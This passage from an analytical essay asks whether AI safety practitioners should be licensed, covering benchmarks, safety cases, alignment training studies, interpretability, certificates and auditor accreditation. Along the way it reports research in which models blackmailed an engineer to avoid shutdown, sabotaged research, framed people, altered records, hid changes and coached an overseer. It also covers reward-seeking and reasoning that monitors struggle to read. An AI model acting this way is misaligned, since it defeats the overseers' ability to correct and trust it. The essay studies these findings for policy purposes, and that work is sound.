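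Yu and colleagues suggest one correction. For each type of harm, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by that type's share of requests in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language, which looks like similar performance. In a large collection of real conversations, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate. The estimated exposure is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 90,000 requests, for self-harm and 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 1 in 15,000, for hate. By this measure, users get hateful answers about six times as often as harmful answers about self-harm. The method counts each answer equally, so it doesn't measure which type does more damage.

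Examiners could write good questions about all this, such as why two similar refusal rates can hide different risks, or why halving a model's score for toxic language need not halve the harm it does. But they could not ask which benchmark best measures safety. Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for better benchmarks, but most current designers do not follow them, so they are proposals rather than agreed practice.

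There is more agreement about which harms to look for. Yu and colleagues mention the *International AI Safety Report*, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, among the works that catalogue harms from bias to risks to society as a whole. An examiner could use a shared list to ask candidates to recognise a type of harm. The list would not settle how likely each harm is, which the schools of alignment research disagree about.

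### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators have written them for decades, and AI companies have started to do so. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and would require one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

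Examiners can easily test whether candidates understand the form of a safety argument. Suppose a company argues that a model cannot break out of its test environment because an earlier version tried and failed. A candidate should notice that the evidence concerns a different model. If the company argues instead that the model would never try to break out because it behaved well in tests, a candidate should ask whether the model could have detected that it was being tested.

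The schools of alignment research disagree about how much that second doubt should count against the case. A nuclear inspector can compare a safety case with decades of records from similar reactors, whereas an AI company's safety case is usually about a model that nobody has used before. Examiners could test whether a candidate can find a flaw in a safety case, but they could not yet defend a single answer on whether the case is good enough.

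### Does alignment training generalise?

The largest gap in the field's knowledge is whether good behaviour in training carries over to situations the training did not include. Anthropic's researchers have published both encouraging and discouraging accounts on this question within seven months.

The encouraging study began with a test that models had failed badly. Researchers gave an AI agent a fictional job reading a company's email, from which it learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies often threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, and tested each version for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The original model did these things 22% of the time on average.

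The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then wrote new transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text, it fell to about 1%.

Next the researchers used examples in which a human user, rather than the assistant, faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer. The model never practised resisting a temptation itself, yet it improved just as much on the test, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

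In a separate experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on transcripts that resembled the test had improved the test score but not the audit result, whereas training on the advice produced the best overall result. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near-copies of the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

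Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave the discouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post summarises the team's experience rather than an experiment, so it gives no rate to compare with the 3% or the 19%.

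The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training generalised and another did not, but say they do not fully understand why. They ran their experiments on smaller models at a single company and do not know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. Lindsey's remark suggests that such successes are not yet typical.

Other work at the company makes a general answer even harder. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had a model read documents about the behaviour its developers wanted before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had read. After models had improved on the blackmail test, Anthropic also described agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled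 a transcript and coached a person standing in for a human overseer.

Whether alignment training generalises is not settled enough to examine, because an examiner could not defend any answer as correct. An exam could instead ask what a company may conclude if it trains its model on scenarios like those in its safety test and the test score improves. The company may conclude very little until it has tried the model on situations unlike the training, and Kutasov and Lindsey would probably both accept that answer.

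### Toward a theory of training

If researchers had a theory that predicted which habits training produces, they would not need a separate experiment for every training method. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written by a team from four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a framework for such a theory. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward.

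An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, used a mathematical toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training made models behave better. Both may be true, since variety could help a model learn whatever the rewards have in common, good or bad. But a candidate who had read only one of these works would describe the benefits of variety differently from a candidate who had read only the other.

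*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes its theory from biology. The Price equation gives the change in the average value of a trait, z, from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here w is the number of offspring each individual leaves, Cov is the covariance, and E and a bar both mark averages. The first term on the right side is selection, which raises a trait if individuals that have it leave more offspring. The second term covers changes between parent and child.

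Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times, and 50 of the answers contain the phrase "let me double-check". Of those 50, 40 are correct, and of the other 50, 20 are correct. If training copied only the correct answers, 40 of the 60 copied answers would contain the phrase, so its share would rise from 50% to 67%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance is 0.1 and the average w is 0.6, and 0.1 / 0.6 is about 0.17. The phrase could have spread without helping the model answer correctly, if it tended to appear alongside something that did help. A harmless-looking reward might spread an unwanted trait in the same way.

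Real training adjusts a network gradually and does not copy answers, so the researchers had to check whether the equation applies. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked patterns of activity inside the model. They adjusted only the layers after the one they measured, so that any change in the patterns had to come from selection. Patterns that were initially linked to correct answers tended to change in the direction the equation implied, and patterns with no such link mostly stayed near their starting level. The size of the change was harder to predict from the initial link.

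This is a promising result on a narrow task, and an examiner could already set calculations on it. But nobody has shown that it predicts dangerous traits in the largest models. According to the Apollo framework's own summary, qualitative arguments "currently dominate" the discussion of how traits spread.

The experimental findings are not much firmer. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test of whether reinforcement learning makes a model seek reward for its own sake. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a repeat of the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement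 learning, in which the effect did not appear. This was one person's project for a training course, on a different model, so it does not refute the original, but it does show that an examiner would be unwise to mark "reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers" as simply true.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers once hoped to fully explain how a neural network works, and such an explanation would have made an excellent syllabus. Two of the leading teams have set that goal aside. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) explained that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, attributing it to the difficulty of a complete account and the company's need for help with misbehaviour that was already happening.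 Someone who trained for the older programme in 2024 would have learned to answer a question that both teams now consider a lower priority.

Newer tools change even faster. During 2026 Anthropic's team introduced the Jacobian lens, which picks out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It discards some of the noisiest data and includes a refinement that others had published in the meantime. This knowledge is written down, but the team advises against relying on it too much, asking readers to treat the notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. Lindsey thinks tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are useful enough to run in Anthropic's monitors, but not reliable enough to be the main defence.

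Monitors that read the model's written reasoning have been more dependable so far. Levine recounts that the people who investigated the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 relied on transcripts in which the AI agents reasoned in plain English about how to carry it out. An examiner could give candidates such a transcript and ask them to find where the agent decided to break a rule.

Skill at reading transcripts may go out of date before a licence does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A practitioner who qualified this year by reading transcripts could soon face a model whose transcripts omit the important step.

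### When AI does the research

Practitioners have plenty of methods for reducing particular kinds of misbehaviour and can measure whether they work, but they have not solved the problems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), a blog post by a researcher who teaches a course on the subject, gives the author's impression that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable. It adds that nobody had fully solved dishonesty, models gaming their rewards, or resistance to deliberate attacks. The post's graphs are sketches and do not plot real data.

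The best methods may also change quickly, because AI systems now search for them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, checked the result on safety benchmarks and tried to improve on it. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, but the agents' best methods did better. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas did not help.

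The best of the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is more evidence that some alignment training generalises. The comparison with human researchers was not quite even, because the humans had one working day while the agents could keep working towards a better score. That hardly matters to an examiner, because the correct answer to a question about the best way to reduce deception would change whenever the agents found a better one. Faster research would also make the material in general go out of date sooner, and it may already do so too quickly for a seven-year revision cycle.

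AI research assistants also change which knowledge a practitioner needs. Chen and colleagues chose misbehaviour that public benchmarks can already measure, partly so that they could judge fixes by an objective score instead of relying on a fallible person. They left aside problems that only human judgement can check, because an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed there. Examiners would also prefer tasks with objective scores. Wilensky's warning about easily programmed knowledge therefore applies to AI safety, whose most examinable skills may be the ones its members soon stop using.

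A person would still have to judge the machine's work, and Siddique thinks this is hard. He argues that when engineers start from an AI system's hazard analysis, they tend to look for the types of hazard it listed, spend most of their time checking its findings, doubt any hazard they find that it missed, and get less time from managers who have seen how fast it works. He estimates, but has not measured, that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort. In his model the four effects multiply, so if each left an engineer 80% as effective as before, together they would leave the engineer about 41% as effective.

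Siddique cites tests in which language models produced useful but uneven hazard analyses. In one, only 19 to 37% of the scenarios from four leading models were valid. Models have improved since, which makes it more tempting for engineers to start from an AI draft. In one approach he favours, the engineer analyses the system alone before asking the AI to look for gaps. Examiners could test the engineer's solo analysis in an ordinary examination room by providing a description of the robot and paper, but no computer.

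## Should AI safety licensing wait for settled knowledge or help to create it?

Examiners could already test AI safety practitioners on statistics and hazard analysis, but they could not defend any answer on whether alignment training generalises. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks legislatures should start licensing practitioners now rather than wait for researchers to settle such questions, because licensing would help the field mature. She presents this as a reply to Bryan Choi, another law professor, who she says doubts that a professional standard suits such a young and divided field. Choi's own articles, however, make a different argument.

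### Choi on the professional standard

Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, and the patient sues the developer. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done, and may decide that the whole industry is careless. In a malpractice case, the kind patients bring against doctors, the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession. If the profession has rival schools, a defendant who followed the customs of a small school is not liable, even if most colleagues think that school is wrong.

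In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argued that courts need the malpractice standard where experts disagree. He set three conditions for it: the science is uncertain enough that practitioners must rely on judgement, bad outcomes happen even when practitioners are competent, and society can't do without the service. He had already concluded that ordinary software developers meet all three.

Choi was less sure about people who build AI models, partly because society did not yet depend on them. He compared AI to early aviation. In 1938 an authoritative summary of American accident law classed flying as ultrahazardous, because aircraft were hard to control and few people needed them. Operators therefore had to pay for crashes even if nobody had been careless. Choi preferred the same strict liability for AI for the time being.

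He also expected AI modellers to agree more than programmers do. Someone training a neural network mostly picks from a short list of methods that have worked before, often reuses other people's data, and can measure the network's errors more easily than a programmer can measure the quality of a program. If experts came to agree on basic standards, a jury could judge AI modellers by whether they took ordinary reasonable care.

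So Choi treats a lack of consensus as a reason for the professional standard, nearly the reverse of the view Sharma attributes to him. In a later essay, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he went further and called the professional standard "arguably" a better fit for AI, because practices were still changing quickly. His doubt that society depends on AI has also weakened since 2024, as far more people now use it. His forecast of agreement concerns how to train a network that performs well. It has little bearing on whether a model is hiding its aims, the question that divides the schools of alignment research.

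Sharma and Choi disagree about licences. Sharma argues that courts will not treat AI engineers as professionals until a government licenses them, and cites a 1992 federal ruling that clients trust professionals partly because of licensing requirements. Choi calls this view a fallacy, pointing out that courts began applying malpractice rules to doctors and lawyers when their education and ethics were still in flux, so a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for professional status. Sharma's cases are a good guide to how an American judge would probably rule today, but Choi's history suggests that judges could change their minds without waiting for a legislature. If Choi is right, the legal benefits of professional status are no reason to hurry licensing, and Sharma's case for it has to rest on its effect on the work itself.

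### What Sharma proposes

Sharma wants a federal licensing board of engineers and lay people, because AI systems cross state borders. The board would first decide who counts as an AI engineer. People who train models would count, but Sharma leaves open whether those who compile the data or test the result would. Universities would have to teach safety, security and ethics, which few AI degrees require. The board and the professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical standards. Engineers who broke them could face fines, supervised work or the loss of their licence. Sharma would let a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards, because engineers are reluctant to punish colleagues.

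Sharma's opening example is the AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. One review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest images found none fit for clinical use. Other reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested their tools. An examiner could ask about those errors today, which is good evidence that licensing need not wait for answers to the field's hardest questions. But an examination helps only if the developers did not know better. Some companies built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks, and their engineers may have known the rules and skipped them. If so, her disciplinary board would matter more than her examination.

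Her proposal fits AI safety less well than it fits medical software. It would exempt people in research labs and open-source communities from licensing on the grounds that they do not build products for the public, just as a doctor who studies a drug in a laboratory is not practising medicine. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that harm can arise even when a company never releases a model. An engineer who tests whether an unreleased model can escape its containment might need no licence, because the company could call the work research.

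### How a licensing body might produce knowledge

Sharma's claim that institutions force a discipline to mature needs an explanation of how they do so. Her model is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which American psychiatrists use to classify patients' conditions. She says thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, proposing criteria, testing them in the field and inviting public comment. She finds existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison.

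Psychiatrists have had mixed results with the manual. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, praised it for getting clinicians to use the same terms in the same way, but said its diagnoses lacked validity because they grouped symptoms without any laboratory measure. But in field trials for the fifth edition, pairs of clinicians who separately assessed the same patients scored only 0.28 for agreement on major depression, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The diagnosis stayed in the manual. Writing and testing the manual gave psychiatrists a shared vocabulary and exposed one of its weak points, but did not tell them what causes depression.

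An AI licensing board could likewise get engineers to mean the same thing by "deceptive" long before anyone could reliably detect deception in a model. That would help a field whose members use even "alignment" for several different ideals. But six years would be a long time to wait for it. If half of a field's knowledge went out of date every two years, only an eighth of what the experts knew at the start would still be current when they published.

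Compulsory records would probably produce more new knowledge than a manual. Sharma wants standards that make engineers document their decisions, as doctors write consultation notes, so that injured people can find out where a mistake happened. Researchers could use these records too. If 40 companies all recorded how they tested each model and what went wrong after release, researchers could work out which tests had predicted trouble, which no company can do well from its own few models. A law could require these records without licensing anybody, but a licence would give the engineer who keeps them a reason to refuse if a manager wanted a failed test left out, because she could lose her livelihood for agreeing.

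Lawsuits can produce codified knowledge too. Choi points out that under the professional standard, AI experts must state in court what they think the field's customs are. He also suggests that the field compile its worst practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do in cybersecurity. People who disagree about the best way to align a model may still agree that nobody should test it on its own training examples. Neither approach requires licensing, and a list of bad practices would give licensing examiners questions with defensible answers.

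A licensing board cannot easily make discoveries. American medical boards forced schools to teach bacteriology, but laboratories had made the discoveries. An AI safety board could require every candidate to learn a reliable test for hidden aims in AI systems once somebody had invented one.

### Making the wrong practice compulsory

Sharma's example of standards that went wrong also comes from medicine. When doctors began to lose favour with the public and the courts, they let state legislatures take over medical standards. The legislatures wrote practice guidelines into statutes, where the guidelines went out of date and plaintiffs could not challenge them as substandard. Boards also lacked the money to enforce their own rules.

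Sharma thinks the federal government can prevent a repeat. It could refuse to put standards into statutes, keep insurers from weakening them, pay for a well-staffed board and take anticompetitive boards to court. Each remedy relies on the government to resist pressure from the industry. But her case for professionalisation starts from the claim that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI closely and that technology companies can capture them. She does not explain why the government would do any better at protecting a licensing board.

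Licensing before knowledge is settled could also favour weaker technical methods. Suppose that in 2025 a board had told engineers to train their models on scenarios like those in a well-known blackmail test until the models passed. Kutasov and colleagues later showed that training on ethical advice generalises better. The rule would have protected engineers who used the weaker method from discipline, while those who tried the better one would have had to justify themselves. The software tester Cem Kaner feared that licensing software engineers would have this effect.

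The malpractice standard offers some protection against this because it accepts minority schools of thought. Sharma wants to keep that standard but also wants "prescriptive, meticulous" rules, and more prescriptive rules leave less room for minority schools. A board could reduce the conflict by prescribing a goal and leaving the method open. The rule "Test the model in situations unlike its training" would still have been sound after the discovery about blackmail. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same approach for audits, with lasting goals and practices that can change.

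Choi adds a political objection. Some of the field's most eminent members have said publicly that AI could threaten human existence and that development should slow down. He asks whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its leaders believe self-governance cannot work. Lay board members and an outside enforcement agency partly answer this objection, but giving outsiders more power makes Sharma's proposal less like a self-governing profession.

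### What the existing certificates test

Anyone can already earn a certificate in AI governance or AI safety, although neither of the two best-documented ones confers any legal right. IAPP, an association that grew out of the privacy profession, offers one for AI governance professionals. The exam covers the foundations of AI governance, AI laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI systems. It has 100 questions and lasts up to three hours, and IAPP advises at least 30 hours of study.

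IAPP's outline has changed faster than an engineering examination does. IAPP first planned to review it every six months because AI was changing so quickly. In February 2025 it cut the outline's main divisions from seven to four, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. In a normal year, though, it updates only about 10–15% of each version of the examination. At that rate, replacing every question would take roughly seven to ten years, no faster than the American engineering examiners' schedule.

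The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* covers less than its name suggests. The alliance, an industry body for cloud security, developed it with Northeastern University. Most of the certificate's ten modules cover how AI systems are built and used, security, privacy, risk management and compliance. No module title mentions alignment, though the module on AI security and safety may touch on it. The final exam has six multiple-choice questions on each module, and candidates need 80% to pass.

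That pass mark allows 12 wrong answers out of 60. A candidate could miss every question on safety and every question on one other module and still become a Trusted AI Safety Expert. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the badge at "Foundational" level, which is a more accurate description of the test than "Expert".

So the existing certificates mainly test law, risk management and security. Practitioners need this material, and examiners could be expected to choose it because it is recorded and has defensible answers. But a question about a framework usually tests whether the candidate knows what the framework recommends, and the recommendation may be untested. For example, the alliance's course teaches the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Choi notes that, according to the framework itself, there is no agreement on robust ways to measure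 AI risks.

These certificates are voluntary, so they cannot shut anyone out of the work. Their danger is false assurance, which also worried the Association for Computing Machinery in 1999. An employer may take "AI Safety Expert" to mean someone who can tell whether a model is safe.

### When an AI system can pass

The alliance's examination is online, open-book and unsupervised (Theimer, 2025, *Introducing TAISE*), so any candidate could paste the questions into a chatbot. Supervised examinations are harder to cheat on, but AI systems can pass those too. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar examination in March 2023. By the end of 2025, several newer models had passed mock versions of all three chartered financial analyst examinations, which usually take people years to complete. Models have become much more capable since then.

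In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) asks what a credential is for when AI systems can produce competent-looking diagnoses, legal briefs and compliance reports at almost no cost. Lovén argues that people could once treat such a diagnosis as evidence of a competent doctor, because producing one took years of training. Now the scarce thing is a diagnosis that somebody has checked.

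Licensing rules still apply, so a patient still needs a doctor to prescribe. But if a model did most of the reasoning, the doctor's licence does not make clear what the doctor is vouching for. Lovén also expects political trouble over prices, because the limited supply of licence holders keeps fees high while the cost of producing the work falls sharply.

Chatbots create two separate problems for licensing examinations. The first is that an examiner cannot tell whether the candidate or a chatbot wrote the answers, which a supervised room with no computer solves. The second is that the knowledge may no longer be worth certifying, because whoever hires the candidate could get the same answers from a machine, and supervision does not help with that. The second problem is less severe than the examination results suggest, since an AI system that passes the bar examination has not shown that it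 can run a client's case. Lovén's essay is an argument without measurements, and it gives no estimate of how often work that looks competent is competent.

AI safety has its own reason to keep people who know the material. The usual alternative to a human examiner of an AI system is another AI system, which may share the first one's faults if a similar company trained it on similar text. An engineer who can notice without help that a hazard analysis omits a power supply makes different mistakes from an AI examiner. A licence would certify that engineer as an independent check, which remains valuable even when machines can produce the same analysis more cheaply.

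Lovén suggests three replacements for the ordinary credential. The first would certify a person to use AI in one kind of work, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. The second would make the credential holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. The third would have auditors certify the whole workflow, including the AI tools and the people who check them.

Strict liability can't reliably replace an examination, even though it seems that people who can't check the output would not dare to sign it. Choi explains that strict liability makes people use what they know to prevent harm, and if they don't know how to prevent it, the rule only punishes them afterwards. Someone who signed a statement that a powerful model has no hidden aims would be in that position, and the damage could far exceed anything the signer or an insurer could pay. Liability works better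 for AI-written contracts, because a good lawyer can check them.

### Accrediting the auditors

The third replacement, certified workflows, needs competent auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, from AI safety organisations, universities and companies, propose giving outside auditors deep access to confidential information at the leading AI companies. The auditors would verify each company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against regulations, good industry practice and its own policies.

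Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation programme for AI auditors. The basic tier would test knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, alignment, and control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if its aims are bad. An audit firm could earn accreditation through its credentialed staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still help with defined tasks, such as technical analysis. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system and could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

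An alignment endorsement would test the subject that existing certificates leave out. Yet Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no accepted, detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems. They warn against locking in immature practices and against standards that take years to update while AI changes within months. They define four levels of audit assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by a company.

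They suggest that funders measure how often auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion, which could show whether the alignment endorsement has any content. Suppose ten teams separately examined the same model for hidden aims. If their verdicts agreed no more often than chance, the endorsement would certify nothing, and the programme should offer only the other endorsements for now. If they agreed more often, that would suggest a skill that others might learn. The teams might also share a mistake, so the researchers would need to include some models that they had deliberately trained to hide an aim. A foundation could pay for this experiment before anyone awarded any endorsements, which would help to create the knowledge that licensing was waiting for.

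The exemption for company employees, which made the software engineering licence pointless for most programmers, would also not cover outside auditors, because they sell a service to a client. But somebody has to require the audits or pay for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers and government buyers could do so, and that governments might accept audits only from accredited organisations for some contracts.

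European governments have been cautious. In 2025 the British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its name for outside checks on AI systems. The government planned to bring organisations together to draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, as groundwork for a profession. Under this plan, the written body of knowledge would come before any licence.

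The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, calls for companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Evaluators qualify through expertise and experience and do not need to pass an examination or hold a licence, much as West Virginia accepted ten years' practice as proof of a doctor's competence in 1882. A company that searches early and finds nobody suitable may go without. The European approach is more defensible than West Virginia's because the evaluators gain no power to exclude anyone, but it leaves each company to decide who is qualified to judge it.

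### People, firms, models or processes

A government can approve a person, a firm, a model or a process, and each choice requires different knowledge. The table compares them. Sharma mentions that other scholars have proposed licences for AI products.

| What the authority approves | Example | What the authority must be able to judge | What makes the approval out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Sharma's licence for AI engineers | What a competent practitioner knows | New methods replace the ones the person learned |
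| A firm | Accreditation of audit firms, in Brundage and colleagues | Whether the firm has qualified staff and checks their work | Staff leave or checks lapse |
| A model | A revocable licence for an AI product | Whether this model is safe enough | The company changes the model |
| A process | Lovén's certified workflow | Whether the steps work and people follow them | The tools or the steps change |

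Suppose a licensed engineer approves a monitor that reads a coding agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. Six months later, the engineer has left and the company has switched to a newer agent that writes out much less of its reasoning, so the monitor misses most of what it used to catch.

The engineer's licence is still valid, and the licensing board has no reason to investigate. If the company also needed accreditation as a firm, it would have to employ another qualified person, who might notice. If it needed a licence for each model, the switch would lead to a review, but the reviewers would have to decide whether the new agent was safe enough, the question the field disagrees about most. A certified process could require staff to plant some sabotage and rerun the monitor whenever the agent changes, which they could do without agreeing on any theory of alignment.

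Process rules therefore suit the parts of the work that change fastest. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding. The weakness of process rules is that people can follow the steps without caring whether they work. For example, staff might test a monitor with the same crude sabotage every time, and it would always pass.

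Someone has to notice that the planted sabotage is too easy and say so to a manager who wants to release the product. Sharma's best argument for licensing people is that a licence gives that person a professional duty to cite and a reason to fear breaking it. An examiner could test today whether candidates recognise a test that is too easy. But the engineer would not need a licence under the usual American exemption for company employees.
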